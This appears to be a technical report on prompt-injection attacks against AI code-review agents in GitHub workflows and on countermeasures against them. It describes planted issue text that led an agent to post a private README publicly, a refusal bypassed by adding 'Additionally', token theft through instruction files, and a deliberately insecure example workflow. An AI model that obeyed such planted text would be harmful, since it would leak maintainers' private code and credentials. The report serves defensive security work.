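Since GitHub's cache change, a workflow run that an outsider can start in the context of the default branch can still read that branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This blocks the step that connected Cline's issue bot to the project's release credentials.

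Workflows that start on a schedule, on a push or by hand can still write to the cache. An attacker who steals a token that can start workflows, like the one Pillar Security found in Gemini CLI's repository, might therefore still be able to write to it. The change also does not protect secrets in the job where the attack begins, such as the model key in Cline's job.

The July change concerns attackers who already have a credential, which they often use to push a new workflow that sends out the project's secrets. GitHub (2026) now holds workflow runs that look malicious until a collaborator with write access approves them in a logged-in browser session, so a stolen token isn't enough to approve them. This could limit the damage from a compromised review bot whose token can edit workflow files, as the Claude app's token could.

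The hold covers only public repositories. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) describes a tool that used stolen tokens to add a workflow to every repository they could open. The workflow printed the repository's secrets into the run's log, encoded so that GitHub's log filter would not recognise them. Wiz recovered more than 13,500 branches that the tool had created through over 850 compromised accounts. GitHub's hold stopped the attack in public repositories, but Wiz found that the workflows had run in private ones, where companies often keep production credentials.

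### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separate reading from writing

GitHub made Agentic Workflows available in February 2026. A maintainer describes a task in Markdown, and a compiler turns the description into a GitHub Actions workflow. The agent can be Claude, Codex or Copilot. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to read things it shouldn't and misuse its permitted channels. They therefore tried to limit what a manipulated agent could do. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages:

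1. GitHub checks the role of whoever started the run and cleans the text that the agent will read. It converts HTML tags to plain text, strips control characters and removes links to unapproved sites.
2. The agent runs in a container with read-only permissions. A firewall limits its connections, and a separate proxy holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests to the model.
3. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it writes a proposal to a file. It cannot make the change itself.
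4. After the agent has finished, fixed rules check the type, number and content of the proposals. A second AI agent looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy.
5. If the proposals pass, a separate job makes the changes, with only the write permissions that those changes need.

This design keeps the model key, the target of several earlier attacks including Guan's planted title, out of the agent's container. However, GitHub warns that the proxy does not distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. An attacker who ran code there could probably still use the model at the project's expense.

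The write job gives less protection against corrupted reviews. A comment that fails to mention a dangerous line contains no secret or malicious patch, and posting comments is the bot's job. The second agent might detect the problem, but it is also a language model reading output that the attacker may have influenced. The possible harm also depends on which changes the maintainer allows. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the write job can even merge pull requests automatically if the maintainer configures it to.

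Agentic Workflows face the same conflict as other review bots on public projects, because protecting a project from strangers' pull requests can mean not reviewing them. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows that start on `pull_request` ignore forks by default, though a maintainer can allow particular forks or all of them.

### GitLost and access to other repositories

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on Agentic Workflows that did not need to steal a credential or write anything without permission. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, replied with a comment, and could read other public and private repositories in the organisation.

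Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a sales executive's notes from a customer meeting. Its requests included a question about the README file of a private repository. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment.

Copilot's safety training was one obstacle. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the instruction but followed the same instruction when it began with "Additionally". Noma attributes this to the model treating the instruction as part of a task it had already accepted.

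The leak was possible because the workflow had read access to other repositories, which GitHub doesn't grant by default. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* says that reading any repository other than the workflow's own requires a personal access token or a GitHub App. With only the built-in token, the agent could not have opened the private file, even if it had followed all the instructions in the issue.

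GitHub's safeguards were mostly aimed at other attacks. The agent had read-only permissions, but the attack needed only read access. The instructions were in plain English, so cleaning the text would not have removed them. There was no reason for the firewall to block a comment on GitHub, and a README may contain nothing that a filter would recognise as a secret. The role check probably applied to the automation that assigned the issue, since the assignment started the run. If so, it had the same weakness as Claude Code Action, where a maintainer's permissions let in a stranger's text.

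The second agent, which is supposed to check for policy violations, should have had the best chance of stopping the comment. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says this check runs automatically when a workflow can propose changes. If it ran in Noma's test, it didn't prevent the leak.

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights describes it as an over-permissioned workflow with a guardrail that an attacker could bypass by changing the wording of a request, which fits the evidence better. Noma attacked its own repositories, so the test doesn't show how many organisations have given an agent such broad access. GitHub's documentation says that the design does not protect against wrongly assigned permissions. Still, the product let a maintainer set up an agent that could access private code, read text from strangers and post public comments, which are the three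 parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Noma informed GitHub before publishing, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) says Noma published with GitHub's knowledge. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the note and did not respond to The Register's questions.

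The Next Web also reports that GitLost has no fix in code. That is true of prompt injection in general, but ordinary software could prevent this leak by blocking an agent from posting publicly once it has read a private repository. In March, GitHub had promised controls "in the coming months" based on whether a repository was public or private and on the role of a text's author. Either control could have stopped Noma's attack.

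GitHub had already removed one reason to store a powerful token. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced on 11 June that workflows in an organisation's repositories can use the built-in token to pay for Copilot. Workflows that read several repositories still need a separate credential. The safest choice is a GitHub App that can access only the repositories the task requires, and no private repositories if the agent responds to the public.

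### Code scanning for prompt injection

On 28 October 2026, GitHub released a preview of a code-scanning feature that flags prompt-injection risks in pull requests. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* describes the feature, called AI applications scanning, as a separate control that detects risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents. ("Indirect" means that the instructions do not come from the model's user.)

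The feature scans a team's own code for weaknesses. It could warn the developers of a review bot that their program puts a pull request's title straight into a prompt, but it isn't meant to detect titles written to manipulate a project's review bot. A project that only uses a bot would therefore get little direct protection, though it would benefit if the bot's vendor used the scan.

GitHub had taken a smaller step in July, when it announced in its notes on CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) that CodeQL, its conventional analyser, could check JavaScript and TypeScript programs for injection into system prompts. *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026), which GitHub published the same month, announced a preview in which a model looks for security flaws.

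AI Scan for pull requests looks for ordinary flaws, such as weak encryption, in languages that CodeQL doesn't cover. It has tighter limits than most review bots. It skips pull requests from forks, and it ignores instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, so an attacker can't use those files to steer it. Its findings cannot block a merge. GitHub has been more willing to give authority to Copilot's code reviews.

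### Copilot approvals that count towards merging

Many projects require at least one approval before anyone can merge a pull request. Copilot code review, GitHub's hosted review bot, could originally only comment on pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, announced a preview in which Copilot's approval can satisfy that requirement.

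Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but it doesn't count towards merging unless an administrator has turned approvals on. An enterprise can keep them off everywhere or leave the decision to its organisations. An organisation can turn them on for all its repositories or for some, or let each repository's administrators decide. Those administrators can also limit Copilot to certain file paths. If someone pushes a new commit, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

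The main argument for counting Copilot's approvals is that it saves people time. A correction to a help page may wait days for a second person who will barely look at it, and Copilot may well read it more carefully. The path limits let a project start with files that cannot do much harm. Dismissing approvals after new commits prevents an attacker from getting one version approved and merging another. A project can also require two approvals, so that a person must still give one if Copilot gives the other.

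One argument against counting Copilot's approval is that required approvals are meant to keep one person from changing a project alone. If a project requires a single approval and Copilot can give it, a developer with write access can open a pull request, get Copilot's approval and merge the change without anyone else reading it. Someone who has stolen that developer's credentials can do the same, and the Gheist campaign shows how many such credentials are in circulation. A person without write access would still need someone to merge the pull request, unless the project merges approved changes automatically.

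Counting the approval also makes a corrupted review more useful to an attacker. hackerbot-claw tried to get Claude to declare its pull request ready to merge, and Amiet showed that outsiders could use Qodo's bot to supply an approval on GitLab. An attacker may not need to plant instructions. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers sometimes approved changes that remained exploitable, though it did not test Copilot.

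Copilot may also approve its own work. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's coding agent. If a project also lets Copilot approve those pull requests, the same company's system both writes and approves the code. A second review is most useful when the reviewer is likely to notice different mistakes than the author would, which is doubtful here.

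Projects that run other review bots in their workflows must similarly decide whether to enable the setting "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests". The IT company ConSol recommends leaving it off. It gives the example of a release workflow that opens a pull request, then approves and merges it without human review.

On balance, it is reasonable to use Copilot's approval alongside a person's, or on its own for files that cannot affect how the software or its automation runs. Maintainers need to choose those files carefully. A rule meant for documentation, for example, would include CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md if it covered every Markdown file. GitHub (2026) announced in June that Copilot code review now follows the AGENTS.md file in a repository's main folder. An attacker who got a harmful edit to that file approved could therefore influence Copilot's later reviews.

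## Which countermeasures stop which attacks

GitHub's new defaults help every project, but a maintainer who runs a review bot still has to secure the bot's own workflow. Isbarov and colleagues used GitInject to measure how much the usual settings help against the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request: four that steal a credential, four that corrupt the review, and one that runs up the model bill. Six of the nine use an instruction file.

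All nine attacks worked against the undefended workflows. The researchers repeated each attack five times with each countermeasure in place. To see what each countermeasure broke, they also gave the bots five legitimate review tasks, including finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting out-of-date documentation.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked | Tasks that still worked |
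|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't store the checkout token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three of the above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Ignore pull requests from outsiders (author filter) | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three, plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the bot advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

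### How the three cheap settings work

The `persist-credentials: false` setting, which stops the checkout action from leaving the GITHUB_TOKEN on disk, defeated the three attacks that tried to steal the token from there. It didn't prevent the theft of the Gemini API key, which the checkout action never handles, or the corrupted reviews and the bill, which need no credential. The setting removed nothing the reviewer needed, since a reviewer has no reason to push code. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout action, with or without an AI agent.

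Restricting the agent's tools, by removing general shell access and the commands that search or print files, stopped all four thefts, including that of the Gemini key. The attacks that corrupted reviews still worked because the agent only had to leave something out. The attack that ran up the bill also still worked, because the provider charges for the text a model reads and writes even when it has no tools.

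Restricting an agent's shell commands does not always protect its credentials. Anthropic's review workflow limited Claude's shell to viewing, comparing and commenting on pull requests, but the agent still leaked the token when the researchers ran it without further defences. Lisichkin warns that any permitted command that can display a file can also display a credential. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that they blocked the commands they tested, not every route to a secret. The file-reading tool that Microsoft exploited in Claude Code Action was one such route.

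Removing Markdown files from the checkout stopped all six instruction-file attacks, because the outsider's CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md was gone before the agent started. The two attacks in the pull request's description still worked, as did the one that targeted the bill. Removing these files also means the bot can't review documentation or read the owner's own guidance. Restricting tools and removing Markdown each broke one task, and combining them also broke only one, so it was probably the same task.

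A project can take the less drastic step of restoring its own copies of instruction files before the agent starts, as Claude Code Action does for some files, or of rejecting pull requests that change them. Running the bot only when a pull request touches source code doesn't help, because an attacker can add a small code change alongside a malicious CLAUDE.md.

With all three settings in place, two attacks still worked: corrupting the review through the pull request description and running up the project's bill. In GitInject's earlier tests, the first had worked only on GPT-4o mini and two Gemini Flash models, so a project that combined the three settings with a stronger model might have been exposed only to the second. But GitInject replayed fixed attacks without rewriting them to get around each countermeasure. Fendley and colleagues' automated attacker adapted its attacks and got past models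 and tool limits, so the counts in the table probably overstate how well the defences work.

No setting in GitHub or the actions caps the cost of processing a single huge description. A workflow can check the size of its input before calling the model, but this will also reject some large legitimate changes.

### The author filter and advisory-only permissions

GitHub records the role that the author of a pull request or comment has in the project, such as owner, member or collaborator. An author filter starts the bot only for authors with trusted roles. It stopped every attack in the test because all of them came from people without those roles, so the agent never read the attackers' text. The agent was still as easy to manipulate as before.

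The outsider's pull request then gets no automated review. With the filter on, the bot lost only one task in the test, but an open-source project that receives most of its changes from strangers would lose most of its reviews. The filter also does nothing about a harmful instruction file that someone merged before the maintainer turned the filter on.

A filter also has to check the right person. Wiz recommends a filter on comment triggers for Gemini CLI Action and other actions that have no check of their own. Its example checks who wrote the comment, so if a maintainer comments on a stranger's pull request to start the bot, the maintainer passes the check and the agent reads the stranger's text.

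Advisory-only permissions let the bot comment on a pull request but not merge it. All nine attacks still reached their original goals under this restriction. An attacker can leak a token through a comment, and an attack that corrupts the review succeeds once the bot posts it. The restriction is worth having because it prevents a false approval from triggering a merge without human involvement, but maintainers still get the same bad advice.

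### Hardening a review workflow line by line

Microsoft recommends a design rule it calls the "Agents Rule of Two", which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers an agent that damages a project without stealing anything.

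The following workflow breaks the rule. It runs OpenAI's Codex Action on every pull request, and its maintainer has overridden both GitHub's default block on the trigger and the checkout action's block on fork code.

```yaml
on: pull_request_target
permissions: write-all
jobs:
  review:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
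          allow-unsafe-pr-checkout: true
      - uses: openai/codex-action@v1
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        with:
          openai-api-key: ${{ secrets.OPENAI_API_KEY }}
          allow-users: "*"
          safety-strategy: unsafe
          sandbox: danger-full-access
          prompt: >-
            Review pull request ${{ github.event.pull_request.number }}
            and post your findings on it.
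```

The version below can still review strangers' code. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. `COMMIT_HASH` stands for the full identifier of a particular version of each action.

```yaml
on:
  pull_request_target:
    types: [labeled]
permissions: {}
jobs:
  review:
    if: github.event.label.name == 'ai-review'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
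      pull-requests: read
    outputs:
      text: ${{ steps.codex.outputs.final-message }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@COMMIT_HASH
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          PR: ${{ github.event.pull_request.number }}
        run: |
          gh pr diff "$PR" > change.diff
          test "$(wc -c < change.diff)" -le 200000
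      - id: codex
        uses: openai/codex-action@COMMIT_HASH
        with:
          openai-api-key: ${{ secrets.OPENAI_API_KEY }}
          safety-strategy: drop-sudo
          sandbox: read-only
          prompt: Review the proposed change in change.diff.
  post:
    needs: review
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      pull-requests: write
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
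          PR: ${{ github.event.pull_request.number }}
          REVIEW: ${{ needs.review.outputs.text }}
        run: gh pr comment "$PR" --repo "$GITHUB_REPOSITORY" --body "$REVIEW"
```

The workflow now runs only when someone adds the label `ai-review`. With `allow-users` removed, Codex Action returns to its default of checking that this person has write access. Strangers can no longer start the bot, so they can't run up the bill by opening hundreds of pull requests. An attacker could still push a new commit in the short time between the maintainer adding the label and the workflow downloading the change. CodeAnt AI found a related timing flaw in how Claude Code Action handles labels.

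The review job's token could originally write to everything. It can now only read, so a thief could not use it to push code or start another workflow, but could still use it to read a private project's contents.

The checkout step no longer specifies the outsider's commit, so it copies the project's default branch, including the owner's AGENTS.md. This stops both the pwn request and the instruction-file attack. However, Codex can no longer run the changed code or its tests, which weakens its review. The `persist-credentials` line removes the copy of the token on disk, but the program that runs the job still has the token in memory.

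A fixed command then downloads the changed lines as a text file. If the outsider has edited AGENTS.md, the edit reaches Codex as material to review, not as guidance from the owner. The title and description never reach the model, which rules out an attack like Guan's but leaves the model with less context about what the change is for. The next line fails the job if the file is larger than 200,000 bytes, an arbitrary limit. Cutting the file short would be worse, because an attacker could put the dangerous lines after the cut.

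The `drop-sudo` setting and the read-only sandbox protect the model key. Codex Action gives the key to a proxy, a small program on the runner that passes Codex's requests to OpenAI. But GitHub's runners normally let any program take administrator rights without a password, and OpenAI warns that a program with those rights can find the key even if it can only read files. `drop-sudo` removes those rights for the rest of the job. The read-only sandbox keeps Codex from changing files or using the network. An attacker who escaped the sandbox, as Depi did in its own test environment, could still reach whatever else was on the machine.

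A separate job now posts Codex's review. It runs on a fresh runner, with permission to write to pull requests but without the model key. OpenAI used the same split in a 2025 example, and GitHub's Agentic Workflows also separate reading from writing. The job passes the review to the shell as a quoted variable, so text in the review can't become a command. However, the job still publishes whatever Codex wrote, including any secret Codex found.

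Finally, the workflow pins each action to a commit hash, which keeps out malicious code that someone adds to the action later. Pinned projects can miss security fixes, so GitHub suggests writing the version number in a comment beside the hash, which lets Dependabot propose updates.

An attacker can still put instructions in a code comment, which reaches the model with the rest of the change. The worst likely result is a misleading review. That risk is tolerable if the maintainer treats the review as one opinion among several, but it would not be if another workflow merged whatever Codex approved.

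### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recommend

The three vendors give similar general advice about permissions and tools, but their actions enforce different parts of it.

| | Claude Code Action | Codex Action | Gemini CLI Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start the agent | People with write access, and bots the maintainer lists | People with write access, and bots the maintainer lists | No built-in check; Google prefers that a maintainer start each review |
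| Which files the agent trusts | The project's own copies of several configuration files | AGENTS.md from whatever the workflow checked out, although OpenAI calls a pull request's copy untrusted | No settings from the folder until the maintainer declares it trusted |
| Storage of the model credential | GitHub secret, or a short-lived token instead | GitHub secret, which the action passes to a proxy | GitHub secret, or short-lived Google Cloud credentials |

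Anthropic and OpenAI control who may start the agent better than Google does, because their checks work even if a maintainer has never considered the question. OpenAI's setting for making exceptions for custom bots requires each bot to be named. Anthropic lets a maintainer admit all bots, but warns that on a public project this may let in an app created by anyone. Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* relies on the workflow's trigger to control who can start the agent, and advises against running reviews on forks.

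The advice about files is less consistent. Anthropic tells projects that use `pull_request_target` to check out their own branch, and to put the pull request's files in a subfolder if Claude needs them. But Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md files from subfolders, and as of April Anthropic's action did not replace those. A project that follows the advice should confirm that its version of the action replaces them, or delete them itself. GitHub's checkout action also blocks fetching a fork's files this way unless the maintainer turns the block off.

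OpenAI's guide correctly lists AGENTS.md among the untrusted parts of a pull request, but the example review workflow in OpenAI's documentation checks out the merge commit, which contains the outsider's version of that file. The workflow also reads the review prompt from a file in the same checkout, so a pull request could rewrite the reviewer's main instructions. Because the example uses the `pull_request` trigger, outsiders could exploit this mainly on private projects that send their secrets to workflows run from forks.

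Google's approach is the strictest until the maintainer marks the folder as trusted. After that, Gemini CLI accepts the folder's settings no matter who wrote them. For untrusted input, Google's guide tells maintainers to limit permissions, triggers and tools before marking the folder as trusted, but it doesn't tell them to keep a pull request's own `.gemini` files out of the folder. The April advisory, which OSV reproduces, gives the trust variable a slightly different name than the guide does, so maintainers should check which name their version of Gemini CLI reads.

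The guide may become outdated. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and individual subscribers on 18 June 2026 and that they would move to the newer Antigravity CLI.

For model credentials, Anthropic and Google both support workload identity federation (WIF), which replaces a stored key. As Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* describes, GitHub issues the job an OIDC statement naming its repository, branch and trigger, and Anthropic checks the statement against rules the project has set. If they match, Anthropic returns a short-lived token for the model. The token lasts ten minutes in Anthropic's example, so a stolen one soon stops working.

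Federation doesn't protect a job while it is running, because an attacker who controls the job can request new signed statements until it ends. RyotaK's attack on Claude Code Action stole the variables needed to make these requests. Anthropic suggests that the project's rules accept only runs from the main branch, to exclude pull requests, but `pull_request_target` runs on the default branch and may still match. Anthropic's *Setup Guide* adds that if a workflow still contains a stored key, the action uses the key and ignores federation.

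Google's *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* recommends federation for connecting GitHub Actions to Google Cloud. But the login step leaves a credential file on the runner, and Wiz got Gemini to print such a file to the workflow log. Giving the credential a short lifetime helps only if the account behind it also has few permissions.

### The main cases against six measures

The next table compares the measures with the main attacks. "Yes" means the measure would prevent the main harm, and "partly" means it would reduce the harm or work only under some conditions. "Tested" marks the entries for which someone ran the attack with the measure, or a close equivalent, in place. For GitInject, the close equivalents are removing Markdown files (for trusted configuration) and the author filter (for a caller check). Entries not marked "tested" are inferences from how the attack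 worked.

| Attack | Sandbox without secrets | Short-lived token for one repository | Restricted network | Trusted configuration only | Caller check | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit, analyser's configuration file | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Claude Code Security Review, pull request title | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Claude Code Action, `.mcp.json` file | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
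| Gemini CLI, issue text | Yes | No (tested) | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| GitInject, token theft through an instruction file | Yes | Partly | No (tested) | Yes (tested) | Yes (tested) | Partly |
| GitInject, corrupted review through an instruction file | No | No | No | Yes (tested) | Yes (tested) | Partly |
| GitInject, corrupted review through a description | No | No | No | No (tested) | Yes (tested) | Partly |
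| Cline, issue title | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| GitLost, issue text | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The last three measures would not have protected CodeRabbit. Amiet was a customer attacking from a project he owned, so he could have approved his own pull request and passed any check on the caller. Only CodeRabbit could have prevented the attack, with the kind of isolation it says it has since added.

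A sandbox has to keep secrets from both the agent and the commands it runs. Anthropic's sandbox did not do this when Microsoft tested it. Even a perfect sandbox does not prevent corrupted reviews.

Short-lived tokens did not stop the attack in Pillar Security's test on copies of Gemini CLI's workflows. The planted instructions made the job send out its token and then wait five minutes. The token stayed valid while the job ran, which left enough time to start a second workflow and capture a stronger token. In GitLost, by contrast, limiting the token to one repository would have been enough to stop the attack.

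Network limits don't stop an agent from leaking secrets in comments it can post, as in GitInject's token theft. They work better against attacks that run a program, such as the one on CodeRabbit, because the program usually has to contact the attacker.

Caller checks have the most "yes" entries, mainly because they refuse outsiders. They fail when a trusted person starts the bot on an outsider's files. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* describes this failure for the `.mcp.json` flaw. The checks can also be flawed themselves. For example, Claude Code Action's check let in every GitHub App.

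None of the entries for human approval are based on a test. Isbarov and colleagues did not measure approval because it changes the service. If a maintainer refuses to run the bot, every attack fails, but the contributor gets no review. If the maintainer agrees, the agent is as exposed as before, so how much approval helps depends on what the maintainer notices.

OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends that projects require approval for workflow runs from all external contributors, not only first-time ones. GitHub lists these approvals among the protections for `pull_request`, so a bot that runs on `pull_request_target` needs its own approval step, such as the label in the hardened workflow.

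The maintainer then has to check the places where an attacker can hide instructions. OpenAI's guide mentions HTML comments in the description, individual commit messages, and screenshots. Someone who checks all of these and reads the changed files has already done much of the review that the bot was supposed to do.
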